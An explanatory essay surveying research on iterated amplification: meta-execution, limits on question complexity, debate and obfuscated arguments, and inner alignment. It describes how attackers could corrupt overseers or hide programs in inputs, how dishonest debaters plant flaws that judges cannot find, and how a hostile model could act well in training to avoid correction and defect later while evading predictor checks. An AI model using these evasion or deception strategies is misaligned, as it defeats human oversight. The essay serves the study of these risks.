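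Suppose an attacker wants to stop the tunnel and asks Hugh to imagine being trapped underground in a fire. Hugh immediately says that the city must not build it. Changing the time of day or the station makes no difference. But he reacts much less strongly when other copies ask about a bus that falls from a bridge and kills the same number of people. The copies can conclude that some of his horror is about being underground, and give that part less weight.

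This works only because Hugh's intuitions conflict. If they all erred in the same direction, the variations would confirm the error, just as extra votes did for o4-mini on Checkers Jumping. Christiano said that if a reaction passed all these tests, it was unclear on what grounds anyone would call it a vulnerability. He thought it plausible, but not obvious, that people should be comfortable with this. The reply has the same weakness as his reply about fixed points, because Hugh again judges his own mistakes.

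### Trying it by hand

People can carry out meta-execution themselves, so Christiano expected practical experience to settle many of these questions. Researchers could test whether people judge arguments at least as well piece by piece as they do directly. He had already experimented with meta-execution for a while one summer as part of a programming project.

Christiano calls *dwimmer*, the program he wrote for the project, a "rough prototype" in its notes. The user plays the part of a Hugh, typing "view" to open a pointer, "ask" to put a question to another process and "reply" to answer his own. He can also nest expressions, such as a request for the sum of the squares of a list whose second element is the length of the word "hello". The program stores rules for answering questions. When it gives a bad response, the user can delete the rule that produced it and enter a new command.

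The experience made Christiano significantly more optimistic about his claims for meta-execution, though he was ambivalent about whether dwimmer was a practical way to automate programming in the short term. This is an informed impression, but he reported no measurements. Programming tasks like the one with the list also have definite answers and no adversary. They can show that people can work through pointers, but they provide little evidence on whether this would stop an attack.

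### What meta-execution cannot do

Christiano acknowledged several limits of the method from the start. Security amplification with distillation removes only weaknesses that came from humans, not those that the learning process introduces, and some models may be unable to represent or learn a secure policy. It also cannot protect an overseer from the model he is training. Each round depends on distillation to keep the work from growing exponentially, and distillation already requires informed oversight, in which the overseer sees enough of the model's reasoning to recognise a harmful action.

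He thought the largest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all while the group stayed aligned. Even if it did, he expected people to find it hard to tell whether it had made the group more secure.

Christiano later added a note to the post saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He did not explain why in the note. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. He wrote in the discussion there that a comment by Wei Dai had ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification and forced him to lower his goals, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. One prizewinner separately objected that an attacker might get the group as a whole to run a program of his choosing without corrupting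 any single copy.

The most likely reason for the note is an example that Wei Dai proposed and Christiano accepted. A person who has seen many English phrases with their French translations may have learned to translate well, but may be able to use this knowledge only by translating, not by explaining it or dividing it into parts. If no copy of this person is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation will be worse, and repeated amplification may lose the skill entirely. So a method that only divides questions cannot keep all the abilities of the person it starts with.

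Christiano and Wei Dai tried this on a sentence about undisciplined children who could not sit still, which Wei Dai had chosen for its subtle ambiguity. Christiano sketched how copies could divide the sentence and reach its more literal meaning, that some of the undisciplined children were restless. He was not sure that they could find the other meaning, that the undisciplined children tended to be restless, without searching a very large database for similar uses or deliberately looking for nearby meanings that a writer might have confused with the literal one.

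Wei Dai also asked how the group would learn from its mistake when a customer sent back a bad translation. Training can correct a neural network by working backwards through the calculation and adjusting every part that contributed to the error, but the Hughs have no obvious way to tell which of their many small judgments caused it. Another participant suggested that copies could work back through the tree and ask at each step how the answers below should have differed. Christiano did not expect to use such a mechanism. He preferred to add the failure to a store of experience and rely on whatever process made decisions from that store. Wei Dai then asked whether that process would have to be capable of scientific research in general, since the copies might need a concept that linguists had not yet discovered. Christiano replied that it should use whatever mechanism a reinforcement learner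 uses, which does not depend on scientific research.

Years after the original post, Wei Dai asked why people rarely discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more. He had searched the forum LessWrong and found one passing reference to either in the previous three years. He wondered whether researchers no longer thought the problem was important, had no new ideas about it, or were too few to work on it. One reader answered that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

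## Are small questions safe, and are they enough to reason with?

Christiano's first account of security amplification did not say how small a question must be to be safe, but he tried to supply a measure in a later post. He hoped that the Hughs could keep breaking any question into simpler ones until they reached questions too simple to contain an attack. An attacker would then need a more complicated input to convert the group than to convert one Hugh.

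Splitting questions to keep out attacks fails if it does not reliably make the questions simpler, or if some attacks are simpler than the questions where the splitting has to stop. Even if it works, the Hughs may see too little to think well.

### How complex is a question?

Christiano defines complexity by imagining that he has to pick a question at random. He might sometimes type random letters, sometimes ask about an event in his own life, and sometimes flip coins to work his way down a hierarchy of topics. He excludes actively evil strategies. Half of the time he uses one particular strategy, in which he thinks of a random question, imagines dividing it, and picks one of its subquestions. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

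k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question that turns up once in about a thousand attempts has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up once in about a million has 20.

Now suppose that a subquestion Q′ can arise from several parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each of which has N subquestions. Christiano uses the subquestion strategy half the time, starts from the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and picks Q′ from its N subquestions with probability 1/N. Adding up over all the parents gives

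µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The left side is larger because his other strategies may also produce Q′. In his example, "When did [a] happen?" may come up when someone asks whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu.

Suppose that "What does [a] cost to maintain?" can come from 1,000 parent questions, each with 16 subquestions and a complexity of 40 bits. The parents' probabilities add up to 1,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰. Dividing by 2N, which is 32, gives about 2⁻³⁵, so the subquestion has a complexity of at most about 35 bits.

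| Parent questions of 40 bits each | Upper limit on the subquestion's complexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 bits |
| 32 | 40 bits |
| 1,000 | 35 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 25 bits |

A subquestion with 32 or more parents is sure to be simpler than they are. With fewer parents, the formula does not prove that the split helped. Christiano's condition is that nobody who sees the subquestion should be able to guess its parent with a probability above 1/(2N). When N is 16, the split has to remove about five bits of information about where the subquestion came from. Pointers help because a Hugh who reads "[a]" cannot tell whether the question is about a tunnel or a bus depot.

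Christiano wrote that there was "no way" this was the right definition and expected to find a better one. He thought a good method of division must connect questions widely, so that no small family of questions leads mainly back to itself. For example, a councillor might write a message in a private code. If its pieces could come only from other messages in that code, they would have few parents, all very unlikely, and splitting the message might not make it any simpler.

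### A hundred million questions

Christiano also estimated how simple an attack on an unaided person could be. He had in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues had briefed on every problem they could think of. Someone writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano guessed that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random questions.

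So he thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack, and he would be surprised if they did. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and he did not know where in between attacks would start to appear. These limits are about 27 and 100 bits, so the 35-bit question about maintenance costs is still too complex to be clearly safe. If each further split also removed five bits, two more would bring it below 27.

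These limits leave a Hugh with very little to read. William Saunders, who later worked on Ought's experiments, converted the limits into everyday quantities in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

| What the person sees | If 10⁸ inputs are possible | If 10³⁰ inputs are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
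| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The safety estimate is an intuition about a search that nobody had carried out. It assumes that testers would recognise an attack, although an argument that persuades a tester might also persuade him not to report it. It also assumes that the testers' random questions resemble the ones a Hugh receives while somebody is attacking the tree. Finally, it treats questions one at a time, but five harmless messages read in a row may be far more complex in combination than any one of them.

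### What people lose

People who see only small inputs lose skills such as translation, as Wei Dai's example showed. Christiano proposed accepting this loss and continuing to divide tasks, even if the agent eventually knew no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He wrote that the method in effect replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

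Saunders calls this low-bandwidth oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, which many readers had assumed Christiano meant, the person has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as he can. The difference matters because a low-bandwidth person faces only a finite list of inputs, so somebody could write down his answer to each one and replace him with the list. At 30 seconds an answer, a list of 100 million entries would take about 500 years of full-time work.

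Saunders used the list to test people's intuitions. He argued that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth people could do it. He concluded that humans have to work out how to reason explicitly and the AI learns the result, so the method no longer amounts to an AI learning to reason from humans. This made him more nervous about whether the approach would work, though he thought further research could settle some of his doubts.

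Christiano had some evidence that people can do more with small pieces of a problem than one might expect. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows. One debater says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends this with simpler claims, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a group could therefore classify images by working up from pixels. Three informal rounds are thin evidence, and honest debaters did worse in later experiments on physics questions.

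He also expected groups to recover some lost skills by searching, as AlphaZero does. Wei Dai saw a difficulty, which the transit plan can illustrate. Suppose a line has 20 junctions and can turn left or right at each, giving about a million possible routes. A model trained on shorter routes may have learned that turning left at the start almost never works. But if it cannot put this into words, the Hughs who search for longer routes cannot use it.

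Another participant suggested that the Hughs ask the model how likely each partial route is to lead to a good one, and explore the most promising first. The model's hidden knowledge would then guide the search without anyone having to state it. Wei Dai pointed out that some rules of thumb, such as a procedure that generates whole routes to try, do not take this form. The participant replied that enough rules have to carry over for the search to get deeper with each round, but not all of them. He was not sure this solved the problem entirely.

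### A core for reasoning

Christiano's larger question was whether impoverished people are still universal, meaning that enough copies, suitably arranged, could become arbitrarily intelligent. They would lack a lot of knowledge, but he thought this might not matter if the group could learn from the outside world, for instance by consulting a human translator, and store what it learned in the agent's memory.

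If these people are universal, their answers to simple questions form what Christiano called a core for reasoning. A computer that looked up the answers often enough could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. If humans are universal at all, some core certainly exists, because it could consist of the answers to every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small core is much harder, and Christiano thought it would take a better understanding of intelligence.

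He estimated that, if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that researchers understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from people. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was most likely to contribute by finding an explicit core. He expected a core, much like people, to have a way of working on philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational decision is correct, rather than answers to them.

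In a narrower sense, universality is easy to achieve. Ought (2018) built a question-answering program called Affable, which stores a person's actions and repeats them when the same situation comes up. Its author, Derek Elkins, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. After he worked through two short expressions by hand, the program could evaluate every other expression without help, including those whose evaluation never finishes.

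So a few human answers can be enough to run any program. That does not let the system reason about every subject, because somebody still has to choose the right program. Elkins already knew and followed a standard method for evaluating such expressions, but nobody has one for working out what a city wants from its transit system.

### Programs hidden in the input

The prizewinner's objection that an attacker might steer the whole group without corrupting anyone in it also relies on Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program. The prizewinner suspected that any version of meta-execution useful enough to answer general questions would be Turing-complete, so an attacker could write a program into the input.

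Systems often become Turing-complete by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a collection of examples, argues that this will happen in almost any reasonably complex system unless its designers actively prevent it. The prizewinner's most worrying comparison was with return-oriented programming, an attack that adds no new code to a computer but strings together short pieces of code already in its memory. Defences that block foreign code therefore do not stop it. Security researchers found enough such pieces of code in a standard library to carry out any computation, on two very different kinds of processor.

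Suppose that when a message explains how to read the rest of it, the Hughs sensibly read it that way. This lets a councillor write, "Below, 'the line' means the second line." But a long enough series of such explanations, each referring to earlier ones, is a programming language. One Hugh looks up what a word means, another replaces it, and a third compares two numbers. Measuring complexity does not help, because each of these questions may be very common.

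The group needs the ability to run any program to do hard work, so that ability is not a weakness in itself. Return-oriented programming starts from a bug that lets the attacker decide which instruction comes next. In the tree, the corresponding bug would be a procedure that lets the contents of a message decide which question somebody asks next. Careful Hughs would describe those contents rather than obey them. But another commenter compared meta-execution with programming, in which people make mistakes when they divide a task into parts. The Hughs would have to avoid such mistakes in every procedure they use.

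Saunders suggested to the prizewinner that designers might have to accept the danger and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or rarely work. In that case, showing each person less may protect individuals at the expense of the group, because the group becomes worse at noticing strange inputs. A Hugh who read the councillor's whole message might wonder why it contained 400 definitions.

### Can small pieces preserve corrigibility?

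In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that the method may also lose the corrigibility it is supposed to preserve. When he tried to be corrigible himself, he built up a picture of the user from everything he knew about people, used it to interpret the request, and weighed the request against the user's values and need to stay in control. He could not have spelled out most of this knowledge, so he doubted that anyone could divide it into small pieces.

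He expected impoverished people to be too literal and to miss ambiguities. For instance, if the council asks for the second line to "stop at the hospital", it may want either a station there or the line to end there. A Hugh who reads only that [x] should stop at [y] may choose the more common meaning and never think to ask.

The group could study corrigibility from outside sources, such as books or conversations with people. Wei Dai thought the same difficulty would arise there. If the AI shows an outside person large pieces of material, it risks corrupting them and then learning from their corrupted answers. If it shows them only small pieces, it does not get all the information it needs. He concluded that the group could not learn corrigibility safely, at least in any way that was clear to him.

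Christiano replied that Wei Dai was asking for more than Christiano meant by "corrigible". In Wei Dai's example, he asks an AI to make money, and it hacks into a bank undetected because it does not know that he would object. Christiano called this a mistake of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft to avoid being corrected, or if it weakened the usual ways for people to find out and object. He thought it much more plausible that an AI could avoid such behavior than that it could avoid every misunderstanding.

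Saunders disagreed about the bank. He thought the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then optimised it too hard. Preventing this, he thought, depended less on understanding the user than on knowing that rough models are dangerous to optimise, which researchers might be able to teach in advance.

Christiano's example of accidental optimisation shows how much may depend on wording. When the Hughs have a summary of the user's values, he advised them to ask what to do given that the summary is their best guess, rather than which behaviour is best according to those values. That wording leaves room to check whether the guess is right. But he said he did not know exactly what the person in the tree should do to be corrigible, and that a group which acted corrigibly throughout would probably need a larger tree to reach the same ability.

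Wei Dai also asked why the method needed people at all. If researchers could train a person to interpret users by looking only at small inputs, they would in effect have written a program that a computer could run directly. Christiano saw two advantages in amplification. The program might be far too slow to run, but repeated training could produce a fast model that approximates it. People can also express much more than hand-written code, even when they respond only to small inputs. He thought the gain in speed was more important.

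He accepted that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities at first, but he hoped for one that would avoid incorrigible optimisation as the group grew and get better at understanding users along the way. He called Wei Dai's argument "a reasonable but not decisive objection". The argument does show that the method's safety depends on the order in which the group gains its abilities, because the group must be able to recognise that it doesn't understand people before it learns to understand them.

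### Dividing up reasoning in practice

Researchers did not need to solve any of these safety problems to test whether people can divide up reasoning. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online experiments, most of them on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each experiment had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

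One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few within the hour. Ought believed participants could learn to solve the questions reliably with more time and practice. It described dividing up reasoning as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and warned that the experiments probably had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

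Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020) describes another experiment, in which people worked in sequence instead of in a tree. Each of 103 volunteer programmers could spend ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem before passing the notes and code to someone new. Such a problem would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. The volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four.

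The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of code was wrong, and nobody found the mistake in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. This is the problem of catching up that Alex Zhu had compared to the alchemists' lives. The same participant did well when an earlier player had left a job that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

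Goldhaber and Evans did not conclude that the relay was a poor method. The players were inexperienced, each problem got only a small part of the total time, and nobody rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. But the result suggests that success depends on somebody dividing the problem well, which may take longer than ten minutes.

Ought then changed the task from dividing up the work of solving a problem to dividing up the work of checking an expert's answer. Ought (2020) gave an expert a film review by Roger Ebert and had them write a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, whether or not it was true. A second expert added quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges found any step weak, the system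 rejected the claim.

Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Without any argument, judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With two levels of argument and the most favourable settings, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and with another reasonable choice the system accepted 12 true claims and nine false ones. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the results did not show that two levels were better than one.

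In eight of the nine mistaken acceptances, the judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. In one case, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the words "kids" and "brats". The full review makes clear that the characters are immature adults, but the details are spread over several paragraphs, and no short quotation corrects the false impression. This supports Wei Dai's worry about literal readers, although the judges could read far more than Christiano's safe limit of about ten words.

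Machines also had trouble with divided reasoning. The research group EleutherAI tested the language model GPT-3 on arithmetic with nested brackets. Working in steps, the model got 66% of the problems right at one level of nesting, 39% at two levels and 17% at three. Answering directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. Dividing the work helped a lot, but every step had to be right. Later systems have largely overcome this obstacle for simple steps, as the error-free run of more than a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi showed, but the researchers supplied the method for that run.

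### Flaws that nobody can find

The most serious evidence against dividing up reasoning came from work on debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. The debaters choose one disputed step in the argument, then a disputed step within that, until the question is small enough to judge. The judge therefore sees only one path down a tree of questions. The hope is that an honest debater will lead the judge to any flaw.

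*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this shortcut is necessary. An AI may reach an answer quickly using its own concepts, while a version that a human can check step by step would be too long for the AI to write out. Iterated amplification has a similar need because nobody runs the full tree, so the person who trains the next model has to trust answers whose full justification nobody has seen.

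*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported, after tests with human debaters and judges, that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Its example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have factors that nobody has found. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot say which, because that would require knowing roughly where a factor lies. If the dishonest debater keeps halving each range, almost every small claim that the judge checks will be true.

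Suppose an argument splits in two ten times and ends in 1,024 small claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks one claim at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and one who checks 100 has about a 10% chance. Barnes and Christiano thought that debaters could probably expose the factoring argument, because it looks so different from an honest proof. It worried them more that they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs. The method is to choose, at each level, a supporting claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong.

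Honest arguments can look the same. Less than half of each of two honest physics arguments took about 30 steps to write out, and an error in almost any step could have ruined the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on a single step. An expert may know the answer from long experience, but a layperson needs an explicit argument, and the expert may be unable to find a flaw in such an argument.

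Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate and amplification could verify any conclusion that had an argument people could understand one step at a time, however long the argument was. They now thought people could trust such an argument only if it was short enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. The problem also affects Christiano's filter, the second tree that looks for something wrong in the records of the first. The Hughs in the filter may be sure that the record contains an error but be unable to find it.

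In 2025, theorists proposed a partial answer called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without finding the flaw. The prover then chooses an estimate to challenge, and the debate continues there. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each half of the range an even chance of containing a factor. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it cannot show that these estimates are wrong.

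The theorists proved that an honest debater can win this game using little more computation than a dishonest one, but only for claims with stable arguments, meaning arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 independent steps are all correct. The conclusion has about a 90% chance of being right if each step has a 99.99% chance, but only about a 37% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance. In an argument like this, the estimator can cast doubt on a true conclusion by lowering every estimate by an amount too small for the prover to dispute.

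The proof therefore makes it harder to win with a false claim, but leaves some true claims without a usable argument. One commentator admired the technical work but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide up reasoning, and wanted more experiments. Another thought the practical value of debate would depend on how much it costs to train models this way, since current models may already generalise fairly well from questions with checkable answers to looser ones.

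## How could a trained model be hostile when the people it imitates are not?

Suppose every Hugh in the tree means well, no argument converts any of them, and the group gives the council honest advice about its transit lines. Distillation then replaces the group with a neural network, which may still be hostile. Training adjusts the network to bring its answers closer to the group's, but it does not compare the reasons behind the answers.

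Several different networks could therefore perform equally well in training. One weighs journey times against cost, as the Hughs do. Another has learned to guess what the overseer will rate highly. A third is trying to get the second line built, and it gives good answers for now because training would otherwise change it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a maze. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward, so more training in these mazes would not reveal the difference. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent that looks for red things will go competently to the wrong place.

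Their other example is evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. Humans ended up with many other goals, and some decide not to have children. Christiano thought this example showed that the problem exists but gave little evidence of how hard it is, because nobody was trying to prevent it. Developers can train on cases where the intended goal and its rivals would lead to different behavior, and they can try to examine the model's reasoning. He also compared the task to breeding an animal for docility, which should be much easier than breeding it to care about one precise goal.

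### X and only X

Yudkowsky called this difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily check whether a program does this (X), and can train the AI on how often its programs succeed and how few moves they need. But the program might also change the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals (Y), and no score based on solved cubes will reveal this.

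The developers want a program optimized only for X, but they have no simple way to score that. A less careful team can just train on X. Yudkowsky guessed that this and the other extra difficulties of building a safe system would plausibly add two years to development.

In Christiano's slightly different account of the problem, training optimizes the agent only for X, but one way to get an agent that is good at X is to produce one that wants Y. Its actions then serve both X and Y.

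Exact imitation appealed to Yudkowsky because it seemed to avoid the problem entirely. An exact copy of a person has that person's properties and no others, so if Hugh would never hide a phone signal in a program, neither would the copy. A system that learns to maximise Hugh's approval might still hide one. Yudkowsky called exact imitation the most interesting idea in capability amplification and said it was why he remained excited about Christiano's work, although he did not think anyone could use the idea.

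### The price of an exact copy

Exact imitation takes more ability than outperforming the original. Yudkowsky's example was Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player. Building a program that beats Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper.

A learner that could copy a human exactly would have to consider candidates as complex as a whole human brain. Yudkowsky expected such a learner to be a superintelligence already, and developers would need it before they could take the first step of a method meant to make AI safe. They could confine it and let it learn only from recorded examples, without asking questions, but it would then need many more examples. If they had some other way to make it do the job faithfully, he asked why they would not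 use that to build the AI they wanted.

An inexact copy avoids this, but its safety depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy of Christiano that was identical except for having five fewer IQ points. He had no confidence in a copy that merely passes the Turing test, meaning that a human judge cannot tell it from a person. Such a copy could do any harm that the judge cannot detect, and a clever system has many ways to do such harm.

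Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem but that nobody could rely on it. His plan for doing without it had two parts, which he called informed oversight and reliability.

In informed oversight, a more capable agent judges the actions of a less capable one and can see into its reasoning. If the model recommends a tunnel because the tunnel will make the second line unavoidable, an overseer who sees only the recommendation has to work out that reason alone. Christiano suggested training a second model to explain the first, with the two sharing some internal connections so that what one has worked out is available to the other. The amplified system would be the overseer, and Christiano thought it was important for the overseer to be more capable than the model. Before anyone has an extremely intelligent AI, they can have a slightly less intelligent one to supervise its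 training.

Oversight during training cannot catch an action that the model saves for later. Christiano therefore wanted worst-case training, which would look for situations where the model is likely to do harm, prove that none exist, or explain the model's internals well enough to see why none exist.

If both parts worked, the copies could "mess up all over the place", in Christiano's words, as long as they contained no harmful optimization. The guarantee would come from inspecting the copies, not from their resemblance to Hugh. Christiano considered both parts hard and said he would be largely convinced he was doomed if somebody showed him that either was impossible.

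### A million predictors

Christiano had listed another approach earlier, when Yudkowsky asked how anybody could train a reliable system. Developers would train a million predictors of human behaviour, varied enough that at least one of them simply aimed to predict faithfully. As long as the predictors agreed, the developers could use their answer. When they disagreed enough, the developers would pause the system, ask a real human, and throw out the predictors that had been wrong. A hostile predictor could wait for years, but it would have to disagree with the faithful one as soon as it tried to do harm.

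Yudkowsky argued that a hostile predictor would never have to make an obvious mistake. Nobody can predict the exact words of a human message, so even a faithful predictor spreads its probability over many possible messages and gives only a tiny probability to the one the person writes. A hostile predictor could give slightly too much probability to messages that serve its goals.

He supposed that the tree sends a quadrillion messages and that an attacker can corrupt its output by tampering with a billion of them. The attacker has to find probability for the false messages somewhere, so it takes an average of one part in a million from the true ones. Whenever the developers check a real human message, the hostile predictor will have given it a probability about 0.0001% lower than the faithful predictor did. After *n* checks, its odds relative to the faithful predictor have fallen by a factor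 of

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

| Human samples | Odds against the hostile predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 million | 1,100 to 1 |
| 14 million | 1.2 million to 1 |

Seven million samples would be enough if there were only one hostile predictor. With a million, some can gamble on the outcomes of particular samples, as if betting on coin flips. About a thousand of them could gain a lead of 1,000 to 1 by luck, so the developers need another seven million samples to cancel it.

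Each sample is a day of a person's thinking, so 14 million samples come to about 38,000 years. Yudkowsky thought even 100 people trustworthy enough to take part would be a lot to ask for, and each of them would have to work for nearly 400 years. He also suspected that the developers would need 14 million samples for every bad predictor. A million bad predictors would then require nearly five years' work from everyone alive.

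The total depends heavily on how much tampering an attack requires. If a thousand false messages were enough instead of a billion, the same arithmetic would give 14 trillion samples for a single predictor.

Christiano gave up the plan because of the computation it needed, not the number of samples. His best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, and he considered this a tricky maths problem of a kind that people are good at. But he thought that a system even ten times slower than its rivals was almost totally doomed, and running all the predictors would make this one a million times slower. A single network might represent a large group of predictors implicitly, but by 2018 he was quite pessimistic about training one, partly because he thought a million predictors would be too few. He had become more hopeful about verification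 and transparency.

### Asking for help when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) later gave a more careful version of the idea of comparing predictors. Its learner keeps many models of the person it imitates and asks that person for help when plausible models predict different actions. Assuming that one of the models is correct, the paper proves that any event that would be unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the learner in charge, and that the learner asks for help less and less often.

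Michael Cohen presented the result in 2021 in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and Christiano replied with a hard case. Suppose there are N models, one of which is right, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one of these decisions, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action, but nobody knows in advance which decision it will be. At each of the others, one wrong model warns against the right action and the rest recommend it. One model disagrees with all the others every time, so the learner has to query the person at all N decisions. Because the right model is one of an astronomical number of possible models, that would be far too many queries.

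Cohen found the case preposterous as a description of the real world, because most wrong models would soon fail on ordinary observations. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher who works on the theory of AI alignment, then sketched a method for a simplified version of the problem in which the person's behaviour involves no chance. The number of questions it needs is roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

where ε is the total probability that the learner gives at the start to all the hostile models, and δ is the least it might give to the correct one. The first term is small. The second means that if hostile models together start out a thousand times as likely as the correct one, the learner will need about a thousand questions.

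Christiano agreed that this settled the simplified version, but he saw a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. For models that take a trillion bits to write down, he would not be surprised if an honest one took 100 bits more than a hostile one. Each extra bit halves a model's starting probability.

Cohen expected the difference to go the other way, with the hostile model longer than the honest model inside it, because a hostile model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to betray people. Christiano answered that a part is not always simpler than the whole. For example, a program that runs a search and then follows the instructions it finds can be much shorter than those instructions. Neither had a way to measure the difference. The dispute was about whether a hostile process is ever the simplest way to make good predictions, a question researchers had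 been asking in various forms since at least 2017.

### Would the best predictor contain a daemon?

Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017) begins with an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might design a rocket that reaches Neptune but also carries robots programmed to pursue the aliens' goals.

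She turned this into a simple mathematical model using a hash function, which scrambles any string of symbols so that the only practical way to get a particular result is trial and error. A design works if its scrambled form begins with 100 zeros, and finding one would take about 10³⁰ attempts. The aliens know two such designs and give the agent the treacherous one. The agent can quickly check that the design works and knows that it is treacherous, but uses it anyway because it has no other working design and cares more about reaching Neptune.

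The aliens' power comes entirely from knowing something that the agent does not. Taylor found this strange, because the agent is running the aliens and should in principle be able to learn whatever they know, as in informed oversight. An agent that did so would pick the safe design itself. The same reasoning supports Christiano's hope for an overseer who knows everything the trained model knows, and Taylor's model shows what happens when the overseer knows less than that.

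In a follow-up post, *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor concluded that the reassuring argument probably does not hold in general. She now expected the most efficient agents to have daemons and to use some of their resources to fight them, as whales need defences against cancer. These defences might take a large share of resources, because the overhead compounds across levels. Suppose every level of human society, from the whole world down to the smallest parts of a cell, used 10% more resources to protect itself against the level below. With ten levels, for instance, the total would be about 2.6 times the original amount.

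One commenter doubted that a well-built mind would develop sophisticated daemons, noting that the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. Another thought the extra overhead would probably be tolerable in practice but would defeat any attempt to prove that a safe agent can be as efficient as an unsafe one.

Christiano considered a narrower question in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). He asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that predicts his behaviour to a given accuracy could be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a network of simple logical operations such as AND and NOT.

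He suspected that it could not. A daemon that predicts well for its own reasons has to work out that predicting well is in its interest. If it always reaches that conclusion during training, a smaller circuit can skip the reasoning and make the prediction directly. Without that reasoning, the smaller circuit also has no way to decide later to stop predicting well.

He could not turn this into a proof. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and a daemon's reasoning could be so tangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient method could separate them. A proof would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it. One counterexample involves predicting an opponent in a series of games. The smallest circuit that does this may need to contain the opponent's own reasoning. An opponent who knows which games people will use for training can play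 those predictably and set a trap for later.

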